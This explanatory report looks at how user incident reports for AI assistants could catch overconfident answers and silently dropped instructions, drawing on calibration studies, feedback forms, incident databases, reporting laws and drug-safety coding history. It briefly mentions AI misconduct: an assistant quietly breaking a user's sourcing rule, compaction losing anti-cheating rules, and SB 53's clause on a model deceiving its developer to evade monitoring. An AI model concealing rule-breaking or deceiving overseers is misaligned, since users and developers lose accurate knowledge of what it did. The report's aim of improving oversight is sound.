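# Designing user incident reports that reveal overconfidence and dropped instructions in AI systems

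## What are calibration and instruction-persistence failures, and how does a report reach anyone?

An incident report is an account of something that seemed to go wrong with a product, sent by someone who used it or was affected by it. Drug regulators have gathered such reports since the 1960s. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a similar system for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Reports depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and two faults of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are hard to notice: giving wrong answers too confidently and silently ceasing to follow instructions.

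Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. She asks how far that is from Sydney by road, and it correctly answers about 290 kilometres. Then she asks when Parliament first sat there, and it answers 1913. That is the year the city got its name, but Parliament didn't move there until 1927. The assistant gives the wrong date in the same flat tone as the two correct answers, so she can't tell from the wording that it is any less reliable, and she copies it into her notes.

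Suppose a graduate student uploads a folder of forty papers and tells an assistant to cite only sources from that folder. The assistant does so for ten turns, but in the eleventh it cites a paper from outside the folder without saying so. The paper exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The student checked the first few citations against the folder and then stopped, so she hands in a literature review that she believes rests only on her forty papers.

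Calibration and instruction-persistence failures are both subtle epistemic failures, in which a system misleads its user about the world or about what the system is doing, without any obvious sign of error.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Take all the answers that a model gave with confidence *p*; the share of right answers among them should equal *p*:

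$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

So of the answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Here is an invented record of 1,000 answers from a model that misses this standard:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% | −2 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | +2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% | +4 points |
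| 80% | 200 | 148 | 74% | +6 points |
| 90% | 500 | 390 | 78% | +12 points |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, here 79.0 − 71.4 = 7.6 points. Machine-learning researchers more often use the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the rows, weighted by the number of answers in each. It is slightly higher here, at 8.0 points, because the small underconfidence in the first row no longer offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

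The last row matters most for anyone hoping to learn about calibration from complaints. This model got 110 answers wrong at 90% confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would still have got 50 wrong, and the people who received those answers couldn't have told them apart from the extra 60. The calibration failure is in the row as a whole, so any single wrong answer, however confident, is at most a symptom of it, including the traveller's 1913.

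Real models show this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence but were right only 9.6% of the time. On easy science questions, most of them were underconfident. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures can't be used to judge current products. But better models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

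A user might also want more than good calibration. A model that gave 71.4% confidence to every one of the thousand answers above would have a calibration error of zero, but its user would have no idea which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the usual term for the missing property, discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

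Outside tests, assistants seldom state their confidence as a number. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, directs them to avoid percentages unless someone asks, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target, and revised it again in August 2026. The formula still applies loosely to words. One can count how many answers beginning with "I think" are right, and do the same for flat assertions. If both groups are right equally often, the hedge carries no information. Nobody has settled what percentage "I think" stands for, so whether 75% right is too few is partly a matter of interpretation.

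Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Claude, sets two requirements under the heading "calibrated". Claude's uncertainty should fit the evidence, and its wording should convey no more or less confidence than it has. Claude can fail either requirement while meeting the other, and the user sees only the wording.

### Instruction persistence

Instruction persistence is how long a system keeps following an instruction that the user meant to hold for the rest of a conversation or task. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured it turn by turn in simulated fifty-turn conversations, using a second model to judge whether each answer obeyed the instructions then in force. With a single initial instruction, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When more instructions were added during the conversation, up to three in total,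 it fell by 63%. Ten of the eleven models had openly downloadable weights, some were small, and the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one instruction. The instructions concerned form and style (one was to be snarky in every response), so the results do not transfer directly to a rule about sources.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates recall from compliance, because a model that correctly recalls a constraint may still fail to follow it in what it writes. If that happened to the student, asking the assistant to repeat her rule would have reassured her without showing whether it would follow the rule.

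The instruction can also disappear from the text the model reads. This happens in the harness, the software around a model (system prompt, memory, context handling) that shapes what the user experiences. A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long task nears the limit, the harness has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at what the summaries left out. One of their programming benchmarks came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

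Task scores barely reflected this problem, so a company that watched only the scores would miss it. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores did not measurably differ between early, frequent compaction and late, infrequent compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent can reread its goal and half-finished work from files, while some rules exist only in the conversation.

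Dropping an instruction without saying so is an epistemic failure as well as a failure of obedience, because the student goes on believing that her instruction holds. If the assistant had told her that the folder contained nothing suitable and that it had used an outside paper, it would have broken her rule without misleading her. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the failure to tell the user as a fault in itself. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a developer has restricted the assistant to metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. Answering in kilometres without comment counts as a violation because it "misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict". Anthropic likewise wants Claude to make clear any way in which it falls short of a request. Neither rule helps much when compaction has removed the instruction, because a model cannot disclose the loss of an instruction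 it no longer has. Any warning would have to come from the harness.

### Errors, refusals and insults

Both failures can occur alongside factual errors, but they are distinct from them. An assistant that told the traveller "I'm not sure, possibly 1913" would still have been wrong, but not overconfident. The student's eleventh answer could fail to follow the instruction without containing a false statement.

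Unlike calibration and instruction-persistence failures, refusals and offensive replies are also obvious to whoever receives them. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, a 2026 paper on business tools written by language models, calls such obvious faults "self-announcing". In that study, the self-announcing cases were tools that never became usable. Among the tools that did run, between 35.5% and 81.9%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong, and a dropped constraint was visible only in the code. Ordinary software can fail in the same way. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of online services that AI agents call, describes a people-search service that ignored a badly formatted limit on company size and reported success. An empty list might have made a careful user suspicious, but the service returned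 160,884 records, most of them from companies of the wrong size.

The difference also affects what evidence a report needs. A single screenshot is enough to show an insult. Showing that the student's eleventh answer dropped an instruction requires both that answer and the instruction from the first turn, and showing overconfidence would require hundreds of other answers.

### The comparison with medicines

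Medicine has long dealt with harms that a single case cannot establish. Under spontaneous reporting, a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused harm can report it to the manufacturer or a regulator. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody has a list of everyone who took the drug. These reports feed pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. The European Medicines Agency describes them as one of the pillars of the EU's safety monitoring in its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*. The World Health Organization's shared database dates from 1968 and held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*.

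AI assistants resemble medicines in ways that matter for reporting. Very many people use them, a given harm may be rare or appear months later, and people who notice it don't have to report it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the US vaccine reporting system as one model for AI reporting. They argue that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in an AI system, but many similar reports may. They knew of no mechanism in mainstream use for AI that collects individual reports, aggregates them and ties the result to action.

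The comparison is weakest on product stability. A tablet sold under one name normally has the same active ingredient from year to year, but ChatGPT can change several times in a month. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five dated changes to its models between 3 and 18 March 2026. The first was meant to make answers more accurate and cut unnecessary caveats, which directly changes how confident the answers sound. Another retired the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer ones, so a standing instruction given to one model could pass to another mid-conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI also lowered the "Extended" thinking setting of GPT-5.2 by accident, and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February. A report that identifies the product only as "ChatGPT" and arrives a month late may therefore describe a version that is no longer in use.

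In another respect, AI companies have an advantage over drug companies, which cannot replay what happened in a patient's body. The maker of an assistant may hold the full transcript, including the instruction and the turn where the assistant stopped following it. It may also be able to count the conversations in which the same thing could have happened, which would provide the denominator that spontaneous drug reports lack. Anthropic already uses a system named Clio to sort batches of Claude conversations into clusters, though Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all chats yields different insights from reports in which people single out a problem. The traveller's transcript, for example, contains the date 1913 but not the correct date or what she did with the wrong one.

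### Six steps from event to action

Before a failure has any effect on the product, it has to survive six steps.

1. Someone notices it. The traveller would have to come across the right date, and the student would have to check the eleventh citation. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), on software development with AI help, states the limit exactly: a constraint that nobody can check is one that nobody can report as violated.
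2. That person blames the product. The student may decide that she worded the instruction badly, or that she forgot to upload the paper.
3. They report it, which costs them time and may bring them nothing in return.
4. Staff or software code it. Coding means translating the reporter's own words, the verbatim, into a standard term so that reports can be counted. "It ignored my folder" could end up under "hallucination", "bad citation" or "other", depending on the reporting categories, the fixed options available. Drug safety has its own history of harms that disappeared at this step.
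5. An analyst counts it with others and looks for a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation, though not proof of a cause. Overconfidence only becomes visible here, if it does at all.
6. Someone with power over the product acts, by repairing it, withdrawing a version or warning its users.

Public outcry can let a failure skip several of these steps. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after its release, once enough users had complained online about the same behaviour. This route favours faults that make good posts, as Dai and colleagues note, so it is less likely to expose an error such as a wrong date for the Australian Parliament.

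For everything else, the losses in the first four steps multiply. If *N* failures occur and a share *s* survives each step, the number of correctly coded reports is

$$R = N \times s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4$$

Two equally common faults can produce very different numbers of reports. In an example with invented rates, an AI system drops 10,000 instructions. Users notice 5% of these failures, blame the product for half of the ones they notice, and report 2% of the ones they blame on it. Staff code 60% of the reports correctly, so three correctly coded reports reach the analyst. The system also insults users 10,000 times. Users notice every insult, blame the product for 90% of them, and report 2% of those. Staff code 95% of these reports correctly, so the analyst receives 171, which is 57 times as many.

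Perfect coding would raise the three reports only to five, so sorting reports better matters much less than improving noticing and reporting. But the design of the categories could affect the first two steps as well as the fourth, because users may see the categories too. An option that reads "it stopped following an earlier instruction" could lead someone to go back and check, or to realise that the fault was not their own.

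## What can people report about AI systems today?

Someone who notices a fault in an AI assistant can press a button under the answer, write to the company or submit the case to a public database of AI incidents. A few laws also require the company to notify an authority of the most serious incidents. These channels accept different kinds of reports, but reporting the traveller's wrong date or the student's dropped instruction through any of them achieves little.

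### Buttons and forms inside products

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight offered no way to give feedback on the AI. The team compared the feedback forms in the other 32 on 16 dimensions, such as where the button sits, which fixed options follow it and whether users can withdraw what they sent. Then 24 eBay staff each rated three of the products, twelve in all, against eleven usability criteria, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype form while imagining a specific failure in one of eBay's AI features. eBay funded the work and employs two of the authors. The inspection covered only free products in English and dates from around March 2025, so individual forms may have changed.

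On most of the forms, the user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon and often gets a short list of options, a comment box or both. Every list covered the quality of the answer (its relevance, accuracy or tone). Only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and a few of those placed these options one level down. Several options were hard to understand. The eBay staff objected to "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Frik and colleagues warn that without an explicit option, users may not realise that a problem can arise or that the company wants to hear about it. They are writing about bias and harm, but the warning applies at least as well to dropped instructions, which have no familiar name.

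The 13 eBay users readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when the imagined fault was an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When they thought the fault was serious or technical, some instead searched the menus for a way to report it, looked for customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. They did this especially when they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote and didn't expect them to open a form. A flag icon next to the thumbs was no better, because some users couldn't see how it differed from thumbs-down. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this is, but if it is common, a company's thumbs-down data will be least complete for the problems users take most seriously.

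The table below lists the reporting routes for the three assistants. The details come from OpenAI's help page on reporting content, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, and two Anthropic pages, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* and *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. The layout of Claude's form comes from an outside tutorial, Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*.

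| Assistant | Under an answer | Options named in these pages | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs-down, then "Select an issue" | "Safety or Legal concern" | Web form for content that may break OpenAI's terms or the law |
| Gemini | "Bad response", then an optional reason and comment | "Offensive / Unsafe" | "Report a problem"; "Report legal issue" |
| Claude | Thumbs-down, then a drop-down list of issue types and a comment box | None | Email for safety issues; forms for jailbreaks (ways round the safety measures) and for content that breaks Anthropic's policies or the law |

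The forms themselves have further options. For instance, *David Althaus's Shortform* describes how Althaus, a Claude user, chose "overactive refusal". But anyone who reads the help pages first will think mainly of offensive, dangerous or illegal content.

Anthropic describes the traveller's problem on its page, warning that Claude can write things that "might look correct but are very mistaken". It invites users to press thumbs-down if a response was "unhelpful", but the traveller found her answer helpful because it gave her a year, as she had asked.

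People who use AI through a school or employer may have fewer ways to report a problem. Google doesn't let people with school accounts, or some work accounts, add a comment to their rating. If the student were using Gemini through her university, she could mark the eleventh answer as bad but couldn't explain that it broke a rule from the first turn. Anthropic lets administrators of its Team and Enterprise plans turn off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for everyone in the organisation.

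A few smaller products do let users report that instructions weren't followed. Typewise, which makes AI software for customer service, lists "Did not follow instructions" among its feedback reasons. HighLevel's *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses* gives the example of a user who asks for a professional email and gets a casual social media caption. That user can see the failure immediately in the response. The student's assistant followed her instruction ten times before dropping it, and a count of "did not follow instructions" reports would not distinguish between the two failures.

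The traveller has no reason to complain on the day she gets the answer. If she rates it at all, she will probably give it a thumbs-up, because she can't tell that the confident answer is wrong. Many of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected don't let users take a rating back. If she learned the right date a month later, found the old conversation and pressed thumbs-down, she would choose a reason like "inaccurate". She would have chosen the same reason if the assistant had written "possibly 1913", so counting such reports can't separate overconfidence from ordinary error.

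The student has the opposite problem. She may know exactly what went wrong but find no option that describes it. The eleventh answer was accurate, relevant and polite. In the eBay tests, participants liked the options "Missing important elements" and "Left out important info", which are close to describing a dropped instruction, but her answer left nothing out and included one paper too many. She could report this in the comment box, if she got that far. One version in the tests labelled the box "Do you have any other feedback?", and some participants thought it was only for problems that the options didn't cover. That interpretation would work for her, because the options don't cover her problem.

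Her report would also attach to the eleventh answer, although half the evidence is in the first turn. Forms for rating a whole conversation were rare among the products Frik and colleagues inspected. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, each report from the chat page automatically includes the ID of a single generated message (*Report Feedback*). Google collects the associated conversation along with the rating, which would preserve her instruction. In most of the products the eBay study examined, users couldn't tell what was sent with a report, so she wouldn't know whether to repeat the instruction in her comment.

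Few people write comments. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, half a year after its launch. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so the shares among all users were almost certainly lower. About one in nine of the 152 respondents who had written comments had heard back from OpenAI. Of the respondents who had used none of the three methods, 35% hadn't known that they could.

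In 2023, a thumbs-down in ChatGPT opened a text box with a few checkboxes. By May 2024, as Cooper and Zafiroglu note, a list of categories had replaced the text box. The list is quicker for users and makes reports easier to count, but a missing category now does more harm because fewer people will describe the problem in their own words.

### Public incident databases

Users can also go outside the company. Three public collections gather cases from across the industry: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare their definitions of an incident:

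- The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.
- The OECD requires that harm has followed, directly or indirectly. The harm may be to someone's health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Its monitor records potential dangers separately, as hazards.
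- AIAAIC includes potential harm, but the event must be sudden, must have become public, and must take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

The traveller's case does not qualify because she has only a wrong year in her notes and has not been harmed. If that counted as a near harm because she might someday publish the year in a guidebook, nearly every false sentence from a chatbot would count too, and the database would be overwhelmed.

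The student's case comes closer to qualifying, but only if someone spots the outside paper. If her supervisor does and marks her down, she has suffered a loss, and the AI Incident Database could in principle accept her case. She would have to submit it herself or interest a journalist. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC take submissions from the public, whereas the OECD monitor works from news reports.

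In a 2026 case from Australia, someone missed a legal deadline after relying on a wrong email address from ChatGPT. As in the traveller's case, the error was one wrong detail in an answer that the user trusted. But here the loss fell on a particular person on a known day and could easily be traced to the address, which is enough to meet the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. If the user had had a week to spare and had found the right address in time, ChatGPT's answer would have been just as wrong and just as confident, but there would have been no incident. The case also doesn't show how often ChatGPT gets such details wrong when it sounds sure of them, which we would need to know to judge its calibration.

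The definitions fit single events better than rates. A calibration failure is visible only across many answers, so it has no date and no single victim. Sidhu and colleagues list the underlying questions as unsolved, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count small harms that one model causes to many people.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar bias in the sources. Databases built on news reports contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English, and too few chronic and diffuse ones. A raw count of incidents also combines how often a use of the system causes harm, how much the system is used, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. A rising count might therefore mean only that more people use chatbots, or that more journalists write about them.

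The main example is chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 were individual people's cases, so those cases can't explain the increase. The other six were three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

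An incident database can therefore include a widespread failure once someone with access to the conversations has counted it. But editors all recognise self-harm as a danger, whereas if a company published a count of dropped instructions, they would still have to decide whom the dropped instructions had harmed.

After an incident enters a database, someone still has to classify it. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

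One existing scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". It is the most promising of the existing schemes for the student because it records the technical cause, but she can't supply that. Her assistant may have ignored an instruction that it could still read, or the harness may have deleted the instruction when it summarised the conversation. The two look the same to her, and an editor working from her account would have to guess.

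The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The traveller's false belief would be intangible harm at most. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy for domains of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and another for causes. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The traveller, the student and somebody whom a chatbot has insulted by accident would all get the same labels (AI, unintended, after deployment), so these labels can't separate a subtle failure from a glaring one.

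The OECD has also published a framework for reporting incidents, which lists "overreliance" among the possible causes. An analyst might well file the traveller's case under that cause. The report would then record that she trusted the answer too much, but not that the answer sounded more certain than it should have.

### Reporting laws

The legal duty to report falls on companies. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027. They found none in Australia, where the missed deadline occurred.

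The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. For systems the Act calls high-risk, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruptions, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other cases. Article 55 covers the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. An assistant used for travel questions or a literature review would more likely fall under Article 55.

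Neither of the two invented conversations involves anything close to these outcomes. The Australian case would probably not qualify either, had it happened in the EU. Missing a legal deadline can seriously harm a person, and a lawyer might argue that it affects the right to a hearing, but the Act requires the breach of a duty that protects such a right, and it is hard to see which duty a wrong email address would breach. Mengesha and colleagues complain more generally that the definition leaves out many harms that would commonly be considered serious.

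California's law, SB 53, is narrower still. It applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
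4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

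The fourth item shows that California lawmakers accept that a misleading system can be worth reporting before anyone gets hurt. But the item applies only if the model misleads its developer and the stakes are catastrophic. It would not cover the student's assistant, which misled only the student, about a citation.

Sidhu and colleagues cite the argument that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. Overconfidence fits that description, which is a reason to widen the reporting duty. But every extra category means more work for companies and authorities, especially if someone has to read the reports. A wider duty also might not inform the public, because the EU's reports go to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them, and the laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure either.

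A company also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Providers automatically filter what users type and what models answer for harmful content or breaches of the provider's policies, but the traveller's wrong date is neither. People still catch many problems that automated systems miss. In research on AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

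Sidhu and colleagues also read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Eight explicitly mentioned bug bounties, which mainly reward people for finding security flaws, and six mentioned a channel for reporting problems. The frameworks don't cover everything the companies do. Google's, for example, omits the feedback buttons in Gemini. Nobody pays a bounty for reporting that an AI gave the wrong year for Parliament's move to Canberra, so the company would have to hear about that error from the traveller, probably through a thumbs-down.

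## How have reporting categories hidden harms from medicines?

The categories in drug-safety databases have hidden harms from medicines, just as the label "inaccurate" would hide the overconfidence in the traveller's case. This has happened even though regulators use thousands of categories and employ trained staff to apply them. The cases of an antidepressant and the COVID-19 vaccines show where the information can get lost.

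### From the patient's words to a code

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency require companies to code reports in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by people who work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, describes the dictionary's five levels. The most specific terms are at the bottom, and 27 broad classes are at the top.

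Suppose a patient says that a new tablet makes her feel queasy. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, a help page for software users, gives the terms above that word:

| Level, from bottom to top | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Queasy |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
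| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The person coding the report chooses only the lowest level term. The other four follow automatically, because the dictionary's maintainers have already linked them.

A lowest level term doesn't have to mean exactly the same as the preferred term above it. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) gives the example of "Bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of both outer ears, which the dictionary treats as a synonym of "Otitis externa". A count of preferred terms therefore doesn't show how many patients had both ears inflamed. According to LIMSWiki, an online reference work on laboratory software, staff normally enter cases at the lowest level but produce totals by preferred term. Australia's public database also shows the preferred term, according to *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities*, a page by the TGA, the country's drug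 regulator.

Users of the dictionary can request new terms, which medical officers review before each of the two releases a year. They can work faster in an emergency. The release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and an extra release in April added 68. But the new disease was already widely known by then. When a patient has an unfamiliar symptom, a coder has to notice that no existing term fits, which is hard because the dictionary has so many terms that one nearly always fits roughly.

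### Paroxetine and the electric shocks

Paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat, is a widely used antidepressant. In October 2002 the BBC broadcast a critical programme about it and received 1,374 emails in response. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002) read these emails and hundreds of users' messages from Medawar's website for *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*. In both collections, the most common and distinctive complaint about stopping the drug was "electric head", a feeling of small electric shocks inside the head, often with a whooshing sensation. Some users wrote that their doctors had mistaken it for returning anxiety.

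These people were not a representative sample. They had just seen a programme about the drug's dangers or had gone online for help with withdrawal. Those on the website could also pick up the phrase "electric head" from one another. Medawar had been in dispute with the regulator for years, and the BBC paid him and Herxheimer £1,390 each to analyse its emails.

The two men then looked at reports from British health professionals, who used Yellow Cards to report suspected side effects. The regulator did not yet accept reports directly from patients. For *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, Medawar and Herxheimer (2003) obtained anonymised printouts of paroxetine reports from 1990 to 2002. The regulator had classified 1,370 of these as withdrawal reactions, and 56 of those contained the word "electric".

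The regulator had recognised early that stopping paroxetine could cause problems. In February 1993 its bulletin described withdrawal symptoms from 78 Yellow Cards, "including dizziness, sweating, nausea, insomnia, tremor and confusion". Medawar and Herxheimer checked the first 78 printouts and found five descriptions of electric shocks, compared with three of insomnia, three of tremor and two of confusion. These numbers are too small for the order to mean much, but the bulletin left out electric shocks while naming three symptoms that were no more common.

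In the public figures, the shocks appeared as paraesthesia, the medical term for tingling, prickling and similar sensations. Medawar asked the Medicines Control Agency, the regulator at the time, how it coded the shocks. The agency replied on 7 January, in *‘Electric head’ symptoms on withdrawal of paroxetine* (2003), that its dictionary included the term "Electric shock sensation", which seemed to contradict the public figures.

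A second letter, from March, shows how both could be right. The Medicines Control Agency (2003) used its own dictionary, which had several levels, as MedDRA does. The dictionary linked "Electric shock sensation" and many other specific terms to the preferred term "Paraesthesia". The agency's public Drug Analysis Prints listed only preferred terms, so a doctor who consulted one saw only paraesthesia, although the agency's staff could count reports of electric shock sensations.

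A doctor who searched the December 2002 paroxetine print for "electric shock" would have been misled further, because the seven entries Medawar and colleagues found were all under "Injury and Poisoning", as if the patients had been injured by electricity. When Medawar and Herxheimer later read the individual records in that class, they found eleven patients with withdrawal symptoms, six coded as electric shock, four as travel sickness and one as heat stroke.

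Better checking could have prevented those eleven coding errors, but the reports under paraesthesia were coded correctly. *Intensive monitoring of duloxetine*, a study of another antidepressant, calls electric shock sensation a special form of paraesthesia. That drug's official product information also mentioned only the general term, while two patients in the study reported shocks. Even if a coder follows the dictionary perfectly, the detail disappears when someone adds up the preferred terms.

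The March letter included a count at the more specific level. It listed 110 reports of electric shock sensation across all drugs, of which 52 named paroxetine and 23 named venlafaxine, another antidepressant. The agency warned that such counts can't be compared directly between drugs, because widely used or much-publicised drugs attract more reports. That is true, and paroxetine was both widely used and much publicised. Even so, when two antidepressants account for two thirds of the reports of a specific and unusual complaint, someone should investigate. The count of paraesthesia combined these reports with those of every other kind of tingling.

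The agency did mention "isolated reports" of severe electric shock sensations on withdrawal in its September 2000 bulletin. When Medawar asked how many, it answered that there had been 40 by then, and that "isolated" did not mean any particular frequency. Medawar and Herxheimer's later remark that the regulator "clearly eschews this description" therefore goes too far. But the documents that doctors and patients were most likely to read remained vague, with "sensory disturbance" in the information for doctors and "tingling sensations" in the patients' leaflet. In its January letter, the agency agreed that the wording should be more specific and said it was under review.

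Vague wording in a leaflet can also lead to fewer future reports. A patient who feels a jolt in her head and reads about tingling may not connect the two, and her doctor may not either. Medawar and colleagues suggest that the official wording deterred reports in this way, though they had no data to test this.

Coding can't fully explain why most reports didn't mention electric shocks, and most of the loss may have happened before any coder saw the reports. Patients described the shocks as the typical sign of withdrawal, yet only 4% of the professionals' withdrawal reports used the word "electric". Medawar and Herxheimer searched the text rather than the codes, so coders had not removed the word from the other 96%. Doctors may have already turned "electric head" into "dizziness" when they filled in the card, and people with shocks may have been more likely than others to write to the BBC.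 The printouts may also have omitted some of what was on the cards, because their text averaged only 40 words per report and Medawar and Herxheimer couldn't establish how the regulator had edited it.

The comparison between emails and cards supports this. The emails included 47 attempted suicides and the cards 49, but thoughts of violence or self-harm appeared in 92 emails and two cards. The programme's discussion of those thoughts would have encouraged people to write about them, though a doctor is also likely to hear about a suicide attempt but learns of such thoughts only if the patient mentions them.

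### Suicidal behaviour and changes of dose

Medawar and Herxheimer also read 91 reports of suicidal behaviour in people taking paroxetine. The regulator's records had an "Onset Time" field for the number of days between the first dose and the start of the reaction. This field was blank in almost two thirds of the reports, including ten that gave a time in their text.

Even a completed field could mislead. One record gave an onset time of 18 days, but according to its text, the doctor had doubled the dose after two weeks and the patient died by suicide on the fourth day of the higher dose. Another gave 181 days for a patient who had died four days after abruptly stopping the drug. Both numbers may have been accurate counts from the first tablet, but the field had no place to record a later change in treatment.

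Medawar and Herxheimer used the text of the 91 reports to reclassify them. In 22 reports the behaviour began within a week of starting the drug, in 11 it followed a dose increase, and in 16 it was linked to withdrawal. The coded fields did not show the links to dose increases or withdrawal. The two men concluded that changes in the amount of drug in the body might be dangerous, and that the regulator had missed this because of how it processed the cards.

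The reports are weaker evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. Doctors tend to start an antidepressant, or raise the dose, when a patient is getting worse, and a patient who stops may relapse. Some suicidal behaviour would therefore cluster around these changes even if the drug had no effect. Ninety-one reports without a comparison group can't show whether the drug contributed to the clustering, but an analyst with only the coded fields could not have raised the question.

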